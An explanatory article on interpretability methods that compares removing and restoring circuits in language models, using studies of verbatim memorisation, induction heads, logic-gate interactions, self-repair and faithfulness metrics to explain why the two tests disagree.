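# Removing and restoring circuits in language models: why the two tests disagree about memorisation and induction

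## Circuits, memorised text and induction heads

A circuit is a subset of a language model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour. They test this by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour stops, or by restoring the circuit's activity in a run where the behaviour is absent to see whether it returns. The two tests often disagree. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) identified 14 connections, 0.04% of the total, that seem to keep GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model, reciting training text. On passages from web pages, disabling these connections cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next memorised token (a word or piece of a word) from 90.5% to 4.5%. Restoring them in runs that had departed from the passage raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

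The same two tests apply to induction, a simple way of copying text from earlier in the prompt. Induction and recitation can produce identical output.

### Components and connections

The models are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each token position then carries a running sum, the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction, and the softmax function turns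 the logits into probabilities.

A single attention head does the following at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training. The attention pattern $A$ determines where the information comes from, and the two matrices determine what information the head moves. Since the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one head's term in the sum without changing the others. Later layers then compute from the altered sum.

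This additive design also makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), the nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node whose input includes its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers often study, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits for a particular task, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Ideally, it is the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on that task.

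### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation disables a component by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple but rather crude, because zeros may be far from anything the later layers normally receive, so the model can break even if the component was unimportant. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), for example, averages over 1,024 random documents from the Pile, a large public training collection. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input.

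When a researcher chooses the other input with care, resample ablation becomes one direction of activation patching, which copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris" respectively. If the behaviour of interest is answering "Rome", the Colosseum run is the clean run, which normally shows the behaviour, and the Louvre run is the corrupted run.

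To patch corrupted activations into the clean run, a procedure called noising, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one component, say an MLP layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that layer's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the untouched Colosseum run.
4. Repeat for the other components.

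If "Rome" falls, the patch has broken the clean behaviour, which means the Colosseum run depended on the layer's normal output. Denoising instead copies the layer's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If "Rome" rises there, the patched activations were enough to restore the behaviour in a run that otherwise processed the Louvre prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

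Researchers can patch single edges as well as whole components. Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input, and $i_e$ is a switch for the edge $e$ between $u$ and $v$. With every switch at 1 the model runs as usual on the clean input, and with every switch at 0 it behaves as it would on the corrupted one. Disabling a circuit means setting its edges to 0 and all the others to 1. Restoring it means the reverse: a few clean edges in a model where everything else is corrupted. Put that way, the second test asks a good deal more of a small circuit than the first.

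Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that registers "this is an English sentence about a location" does the same thing for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping its output changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on it. If the second prompt had been the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment would have located the handling of language instead. This makes memorisation harder to study, because a memorised paragraph has no obvious partner text that differs only in being unmemorised, and researchers have to construct one.

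### Ranking edges without patching each one

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and larger models have far more edges. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients). The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

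where $L$ is a loss that measures how badly the model does on the task, $s$ is the clean prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of $v$. In words, the score multiplies the change that patching would make to the signal by the slope of the loss at the starting point.

A slope at one point can mislead. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean input and steep a little further on, the edge scores near zero although patching it would do real damage. The worst case arises when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. At the clean input nothing has moved yet, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and so is every score. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs:

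$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the input vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt, and five steps ($m = 5$) were enough. The method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It ranks the edges, and the researcher keeps the top few dozen or few hundred.

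The ranking is still an estimate. For the plain version, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP-IG does better, with scores that correlated above 0.8 with those of real patching on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. However, one of those tasks requires the model to name the right person at the end of a sentence, and there circuits from either approximation levelled off at about 0.6 of the full model's performance, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. Lasy and colleagues chose their 14 edges using EAP-IG alone, then measured the effect of those edges by actually patching them. The approximation therefore affects which edges they found but not the percentages they measured.

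### Memorised text

Verbatim memorisation means reproducing training text exactly when prompted with the tokens that preceded it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formal definition. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if some prefix $p$ of length $k$ comes directly before $s$ in the training data and the model produces $s$ from $p$ under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

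Language models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts. On a test set that deliberately over-represented duplicated passages, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 33% of sequences exactly after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A model whose output diverges from the training text after a short prompt may therefore still have the rest of the passage stored in its weights.

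The definition can also include text that is not memorised in the ordinary sense. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts, drawn from the Pile, to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 still completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The text it completed correctly was mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) puts such cases in a separate category. It classes a sequence as reconstruction if it merely repeats ("Go Go Go") or counts upwards, as recitation if the training data contain at least six copies, and as recollection otherwise.

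The severity of the problem depends mainly on the length of the continuation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have seen. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Cooper and colleagues would count a text as extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds that reached by comparable unseen text and the model will produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Lasy and colleagues used prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens each, which is the safer choice, but they did not compare individual passages with unseen text in this way.

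### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains the token A, then B, and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the rule holds whatever A and B are, so the head does not depend on stored statistics about which words tend to follow which.

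The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. In the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" records that the preceding token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer matches the current token against these records and attends to "sat". It then copies "sat" into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the logit of "sat". A one-layer model cannot do this because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

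To detect induction heads, researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The model cannot have memorised a random sequence, so any tokens it predicts correctly in the second half must be copied from the first. Using a probe of this kind, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When they mean-ablated the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased sentences instead of copying them exactly.

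### Copying and recall

A model that outputs "555-6789" may have taken the number from earlier in the prompt or from its weights, and the output alone doesn't show which. Cooper and colleagues show this with an intentionally silly test that asks a model to repeat a passage given in the prompt. A capable model reproduces training text and unseen text equally well, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

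Copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights do seem to work differently inside the model. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that models which overfit a repeated part of their training data became worse at copying, and that their induction heads deteriorated disproportionately. This is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for memorising and copying. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) gave models prompts containing a false answer to a factual question, for instance that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, lies in the Americas. By adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states, they could push it towards the answer in the prompt or back towards the one in its weights. Inducing copying took a modest push and worked at several places in the input. Restoring recall took a push ten times as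 large, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the model's output less fluent. The experiment used short facts and models of one or two billion parameters, so the result applies to memorised passages only by analogy.

A model reciting a memorised passage can use both recall and induction. Memorised text repeats names and phrases like any other text, and an induction head could continue "Go Go Go" from the prompt alone. If ablating a head interrupts the recitation, that does not yet show that the head was involved in recall.

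## Why removing and restoring a circuit can give different answers

Removing a circuit measures what it contributes when the rest of the model works normally, while restoring it measures what it contributes when the rest is corrupted. The two results differ whenever the circuit's contribution depends on the rest of the model, and simple algebra gives the size of the difference.

### Interaction between a circuit and the rest of the model

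Let $N$ be the set of all the model's components. Let $f(S)$ be the behaviour score, such as the logit of the memorised token, when the components in $S$ carry clean activations and all the others carry corrupted ones. Then $f(N)$ is the score of the clean run and $f(\emptyset)$ that of the corrupted run. For a circuit $C$,

$$\text{removal cost} = f(N) - f(N \setminus C)$$

$$\text{restoration gain} = f(C) - f(\emptyset)$$

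Suppose that contributions add, so that each component $i$ raises the score by a fixed amount $w_i$ whatever the others carry. Then $f(S) = f(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$, and the removal cost and the restoration gain both equal $\sum_{i \in C} w_i$. In general they differ by

$$I(C) = f(N) - f(N \setminus C) - f(C) + f(\emptyset)$$

This is the interaction between $C$ and everything outside it. It is positive if the circuit achieves more when the rest is clean, and negative if it achieves less. Swapping $C$ and its complement leaves the expression unchanged, so it can't show which of them is missing something.

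Any $f$ is a sum of terms, one for each group of components, where a group's term is the part of the score that appears only when the whole group is clean. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to ablation effects. Removing $C$ eliminates the term of every group with at least one member in $C$, while restoring $C$ brings back only the terms of groups that lie wholly inside it. The gap between the two results is therefore the sum of the terms for groups with members both inside and outside $C$. Components can depend on one another in intricate ways without causing a gap, as long as the circuit includes all the interdependent ones. Equal results don't prove that no dependencies cross the circuit's boundary, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

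In GPT-Neo-125m, removing the circuit's 14 edges lowered accuracy on web pages by 86.0 percentage points, while restoring them raised it by 18.6. If the four accuracies behind these differences are values of the same $f$, the interaction is 67.4 points, so more than three quarters of the accuracy lost through removal depended on activations outside those edges. Part of the interaction may come from the metric, because accuracy counts a token only when it is ranked first.

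### Cached and recomputed activations

The notation does not specify whether a component outside $S$ keeps its output saved from the corrupted run or computes a new one from its current inputs. In the usual patching experiment, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it, later components recompute their outputs.

The result of restoring a component can depend on whether later components recompute their outputs or are held at their cached corrupted values. Suppose component A feeds component B, B feeds the output, and each passes on what it receives, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If a researcher restores A in the corrupted run and lets B recompute, the score rises to 1. If the researcher holds B at its cached corrupted output, the score stays at 0. In causal inference, the first result measures the total effect of A, which includes its route through B,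 and the second measures its controlled direct effect, which excludes that route. In the edge patching formula of Hanna and colleagues, a restored edge carries its source node's output, which is only as clean as that node's inputs, so restoring an edge does not guarantee that it carries a clean signal.

Most interaction also arises from recomputation. If a researcher fixed the output of every component, the final residual stream would be the sum of those outputs, and only the last normalisation step could make them interact in the logits. An experiment on GPT-2 small is consistent with this. In a task called indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed someone a drink, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Attention heads called name movers copy Mary's name to the output, and earlier S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers'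 attention to John, the repeated name. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, changed the output of an S-inhibition head, forced a name mover's output to chosen values, and measured the same four-term contrast as $I(C)$. In the median run, the contrast was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, although it could be several times larger for single combinations. The two heads' outputs therefore combined almost additively. But forcing the name mover's output prevents S-inhibition heads from changing it, so the experiment does not measure that dependence.

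Most studies never measure all four terms, because they patch one component at a time. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much this leaves undetermined when the connections between components are linear and the score is a cubic formula in their outputs. Single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of formulas undetermined with two components, and 71.4% with five. In 185 runs on three real models, single patches constrained every formula in the class, but often only weakly. In 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible under joint patching as under single patches.

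### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe interactions as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads, A1 and A2. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and an activation function turns the sum $x$ of the two outputs into the output of the gate:

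- AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero
- OR: $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$
- ADDER: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with A2 set to output 1.5 instead of 1

If the researcher has found only A1, removal and restoration give these results:

| Gate | Both clean | Only A1 clean | Only A2 clean | Neither clean | Cost of removing A1 | Gain from restoring A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
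| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Finding more of the inputs doesn't always make the two tests agree. Suppose an AND gate has three inputs and the circuit $C$ contains only two of them. Removing these two closes the gate, so $f(N) - f(N \setminus C) = 1 - 0 = 1$. Restoring them leaves the third input corrupted and the gate closed, so $f(C) - f(\emptyset) = 0 - 0 = 0$. The circuit therefore explains the whole effect by the removal test and none of it by the restoration test. With a three-input OR gate, the results are reversed. Removing two inputs leaves $f$ unchanged because the third keeps the gate open, and restoring them raises $f$ by 1.

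Real circuits mix gates, which produces partial results. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2 and an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4, so the full model outputs 2. The tests disagree about two circuits that each lack one input. Restoring the circuit with A1, A2 and A3 raises the output by 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1, because A4 still activates the OR gate. For the circuit with A1, A3 and A4, removal lowers the output by 2 and restoration raises it by only 1, because the AND gate also needs A2.

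The memorisation results look like those of the researcher who missed an AND input, because removing the circuit has a nearly complete effect and restoring it has only a partial one. The same pattern appears in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a 2026 study of Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The paper reports a necessity score of 0.72 and a sufficiency score of 0.58 for its strongest circuits, and attributes the low sufficiency to cooperation between circuits. However, the necessity score comes from setting activations to zero and the sufficiency score from copying them from another run, so the difference in methods may explain some of the gap.

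Restoration could also fail when the circuit is complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context into which the researcher inserts it. The interaction term measures how far the circuit's effect depends on its surroundings, but does not identify the cause.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

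The gates so far feed directly into the output. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show what happens when one component depends on another. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" (the vector that represents the token) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 then detects "Nobel" and "Peace" together at that position and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

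Noising identifies both embeddings, the head and the neuron as necessary, because corrupting any one of them breaks the combination. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The head and the embedding of "Peace" are the inputs of an AND gate, so restoring just one of them has no effect. For example, restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" to the right position, but the word there is still a random one instead of "Peace", so the neuron does not activate.

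By contrast, restoring only the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the neuron depends on everything before it. The researcher saved that output during the clean run, when the neuron had received the clean head output and the clean embedding, so the saved value already contains the result of the earlier steps. In the extreme case, copying the last residual stream before the unembedding into the corrupted run always restores the behaviour completely, but doesn't show how the model produced it. A high restoration score for a late component therefore shows that the relevant information passes through it, but not that the information is stored there.

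The same difference appears when the researcher patches single paths. Restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because the head then recomputes its result and passes it on. If the researcher instead starts from the clean run and corrupts every path outside a chosen set, that set must contain three paths, because the path from the head to the neuron also has to stay clean. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising needs the full circuit.

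### Searching for circuits in both directions

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own, and its completeness, meaning whether it contains everything that matters. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They draw two corollaries from the gates:

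- Noising can recover all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates. Denoising can recover all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.
- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

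The second corollary follows from how OR and AND gates respond to each test. Restoring one clean input is enough to open an OR gate, so restoring more doesn't improve faithfulness, but the removal test fails unless every clean input is removed. An AND gate opens only when all its inputs are restored, and removing any one of them closes it.

The algorithm also affects how much of an OR gate a noising search finds. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) tries deleting edges one by one and makes each deletion permanent if it barely changes the output. At an OR gate, it deletes the first input but keeps the second, because deleting both would change the output. The order of the search therefore determines which input survives. Plain edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each edge while all the others are clean. At an OR gate every such effect is close to zero, so the method can miss the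 gate entirely. This argument applies less to EAP-IG because it averages over several points, some of which lie close to the corrupted input, where the other OR inputs are no longer fully active.

Chen and colleagues therefore run the search in both directions. They label edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND edges, those that appear only in the denoising circuit as OR edges, and those that appear in both as ADDER edges. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method mislabels them as AND edges.

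They tested this in GPT-2 small on three tasks, which were indirect object identification, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They used ACDC, edge attribution patching and EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges, and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for edge attribution patching. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With EdgePruning and 5,000 edges on indirect object identification, two circuits found by noising alone differed from each other by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did.

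The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge no significant difference and say their method's contribution is largely theoretical. Edge attribution patching was the exception, because noising alone did not find even the one OR edge that faithfulness requires. The second corollary predicts the general result, which matters for memorisation. If restoration falls short because AND inputs are missing, adding the denoising direction will not supply them. Noising should already find these inputs, but a researcher who keeps only the strongest edges may still discard some. EdgePruning, for instance, kept few AND edges, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a gate's effect being shared among its inputs.

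The gates also partly fit what the heads do. In the circuits that ACDC found for indirect object identification, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, as when a name mover depends on both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output, partly because of how they are defined. An edge with a strong effect in both directions ends up in both circuits, so it counts as an ADDER edge.

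In a May 2026 study of fine-tuning, *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues applied the same framework to larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They located circuits, translated their gates into logical clauses, and used a solver to count how many clauses of two tasks contradict each other. This required reclassifying every ADDER gate as an AND or an OR gate, which discards the additive case. Listing shared components instead would overstate the conflict, because a component that is one of several inputs to an OR gate is dispensable. They found that circuits moved to other components during fine-tuning, more in attention than in MLP layers. On an arithmetic task, updating only the 800 components selected using the circuit worked no better than updating 800 random ones. The study doesn't test whether the gates describe these models well.

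### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change their output to compensate for the loss. This is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. Either head is enough, so removing one makes it look unimportant. They add that the compensation is usually incomplete, and cite a figure of about 70% from the 2023 paper on the Hydra effect. Self-repair reduces the measured effect of removal, so it cannot explain the memorisation results, in which removal has a far larger effect than restoration.

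The name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. Gong and colleagues measured the margin between the logits of the correct and the competing name. Removing the three main name movers lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. When the researchers removed the main heads but froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the total drop was about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could recompute.

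In the intact model, a fully dormant backup head is indistinguishable from an irrelevant one, so finding it requires first removing the heads it backs up. Gong and colleagues ablated each candidate head before and after removing the main name movers, and ranked the candidates by how much their effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

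Outside this one task, self-repair did not follow a fixed rate such as 70%. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself writes towards that logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its extent varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

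Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with its size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

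$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this gives 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. An increase of only 2% in the scaling has hidden more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm contributes about 30%, but they describe this as a share of self-repair in one place and a share of the head's direct effect in another. For the head in their example, the first reading gives 0.09 logits and the second gives 0.15. Their calculation supports the second reading, and they treat the figure as rough. LayerNorm matters less in other settings. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth.

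Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that ablation switches on backups. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carry more than half of the verdict. They moved the signal in these neurons in steps towards its value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting it. Of 81 later units, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the core neurons, even in the intact model. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted the responses at the steps between them fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91). On this account, ablation releases a counterweight that was already there. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response, possibly because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, need not shrink the residual stream.

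Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head from the clean run lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron stops subtracting 0.7. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the logit by 0.3 if the neuron recomputes, so the two tests agree, though both understate what the head writes. If the researcher instead holds the neuron at its corrupted output, restoring the head raises the logit by 1.0, and the difference between the two results makes the counterweight look like an OR gate. When later components recompute in both tests, a linear counterweight like this neuron produces no gap between the results, but a backup that switches on when the head is removed does.

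The evidence from the name movers is mixed on this point. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in that circuit behaved as linear counterweights. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and responded gradually as more name movers were removed, according to measurements by Gong and colleagues, who nevertheless call these heads dormant. The factor of 1.9 doesn't settle the matter, since a linear counterweight also makes joint removal lower performance by more than the sum of the separate removals. In the larger GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the release of heads that suppress the answer from the response of all other components. With ten heads ablated, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. It would take a graded experiment to tell whether they switched on or had been responding in proportion all along.

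## How faithfulness scores decide what counts as recovery

The size of the interaction between a circuit and the rest of the model depends on the score $f$, which the researcher chooses. Changing the score can create a gap between the removal and restoration results, hide one, or reverse its direction.

### Formulas for faithfulness and completeness

Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers usually rescale them. Let $b$ be the score of the clean run, $b'$ the score of the corrupted run, and $m$ the score when only the circuit is clean. Then

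$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit restores nothing, and a value of 1 means that it matches the full model. For completeness, let $r$ be the score after removing the circuit from the clean run:

$$\text{removal score} = \frac{b - r}{b - b'}$$

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this second quantity "kill". It equals 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as corrupting the whole model. Kill minus faithfulness equals $I(C)/(b-b')$, the interaction as a share of the total effect.

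Suppose a model is reciting a passage. The memorised token is the next token of the training text, and the diverging token is the one the model predicts after it has left that text. The logit difference, memorised minus diverging, is 2 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. A circuit adds 3.8 to this difference in either run, so there is no interaction. Restoring the circuit in the corrupted run moves the difference from −6 to −2.2, so the faithfulness is (−2.2 + 6)/(2 + 6) = 0.475. Removing it from the clean run moves the difference from 2 to −1.8, so the removal score is also 3.8/8 = 0.475.

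However, the memorised token still trails by 2.2 logits after restoration, so the model predicts the diverging token. If every position in the passage were like this one, restoring nearly half of the logit gap would leave accuracy at zero.

### The same circuit under five metrics

The next table gives five metrics for this experiment, assuming that only the two tokens have appreciable probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is measured from the clean run's predictions.

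| Metric | Clean | Circuit removed | Circuit restored | Corrupted | Removal score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.0 | −1.8 | −2.2 | −6.0 | 48% | 48% |
| Probability of memorised token | 88% | 14% | 10% | 0.2% | 84% | 11% |
| Log probability of memorised token | −0.13 | −1.95 | −2.31 | −6.00 | 31% | 63% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 4.92 | 28% | 66% |
| Top-token accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

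Probability and accuracy make the circuit look necessary but insufficient, as in the memorisation results. Log probability and KL divergence suggest the opposite. In the clean run, the memorised token is only just ahead of the other token, so a moderate drop in its logit changes the prediction. In the corrupted run, it is so far behind that a moderate rise does not. If the memorised token instead led by 6 logits in the clean run and trailed by 2 in the corrupted one, accuracy would stay at 100% after removal and rise from 0% to 100% after restoration.

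The accuracy gap in GPT-Neo-125m is therefore not enough to establish an interaction in the logits. Knowing how far the memorised token led or trailed in each run would help.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components contribute to it roughly additively, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. By contrast, adding 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Log probability hardly increases once the token is already the top prediction. Accuracy doesn't rise when a component brings the right answer close to the top, so the component that finally gets it there may appear responsible for the whole improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for its parts.

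### Switched models and broken models

A logit difference can rise because the right token's logit rose or because the wrong token's logit fell. If a patch damages the model so badly that all tokens receive equal logits, the difference between the memorised and the diverging token is 0. In the example above, the faithfulness is then (0 + 6)/8 = 0.75, which is higher than the score of the model with a restored circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking the logits of both answers separately.

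Removal experiments have the same problem if they report only the original token. Suppose the probability of the memorised token falls from 90% to 5%. The model may have switched to the other behaviour, giving the diverging token 90%, or the ablation may have broken it, spreading the remaining probability over thousands of unrelated tokens. Both outcomes involve suppression, meaning that the patch lowers the probability of the token the run would otherwise have produced. Only the switch also involves promotion, meaning that the patch raises the probability of the token it is meant to bring in. A study has to measure both tokens to tell these outcomes apart.

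Another check is how much removal damages other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average removal score on the other tasks from the removal score on the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's rankings of attention heads matched the strongest methods at disabling four of five tasks. On three tasks, however, the net score was negative, meaning that removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. The same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks.

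### Exact matches over 50 tokens

Studies of verbatim memorisation often count a passage as reproduced only if every token matches. One wrong token is enough to break a 50-token sequence, while restoring the sequence requires all 50 to be right. If each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is $p^{50}$:

| Accuracy per token | Exact matches |
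|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 98.6% | 49.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | practically 0% |

An ablation that lowers accuracy per token from 99.9% to 90% therefore eliminates nearly all exact matches, leaving an exact-match rate of 0.5%. A restoration that raises accuracy per token from 0% to 90% ends at the same rate, so it looks like a failure even though it recovers most of the tokens.

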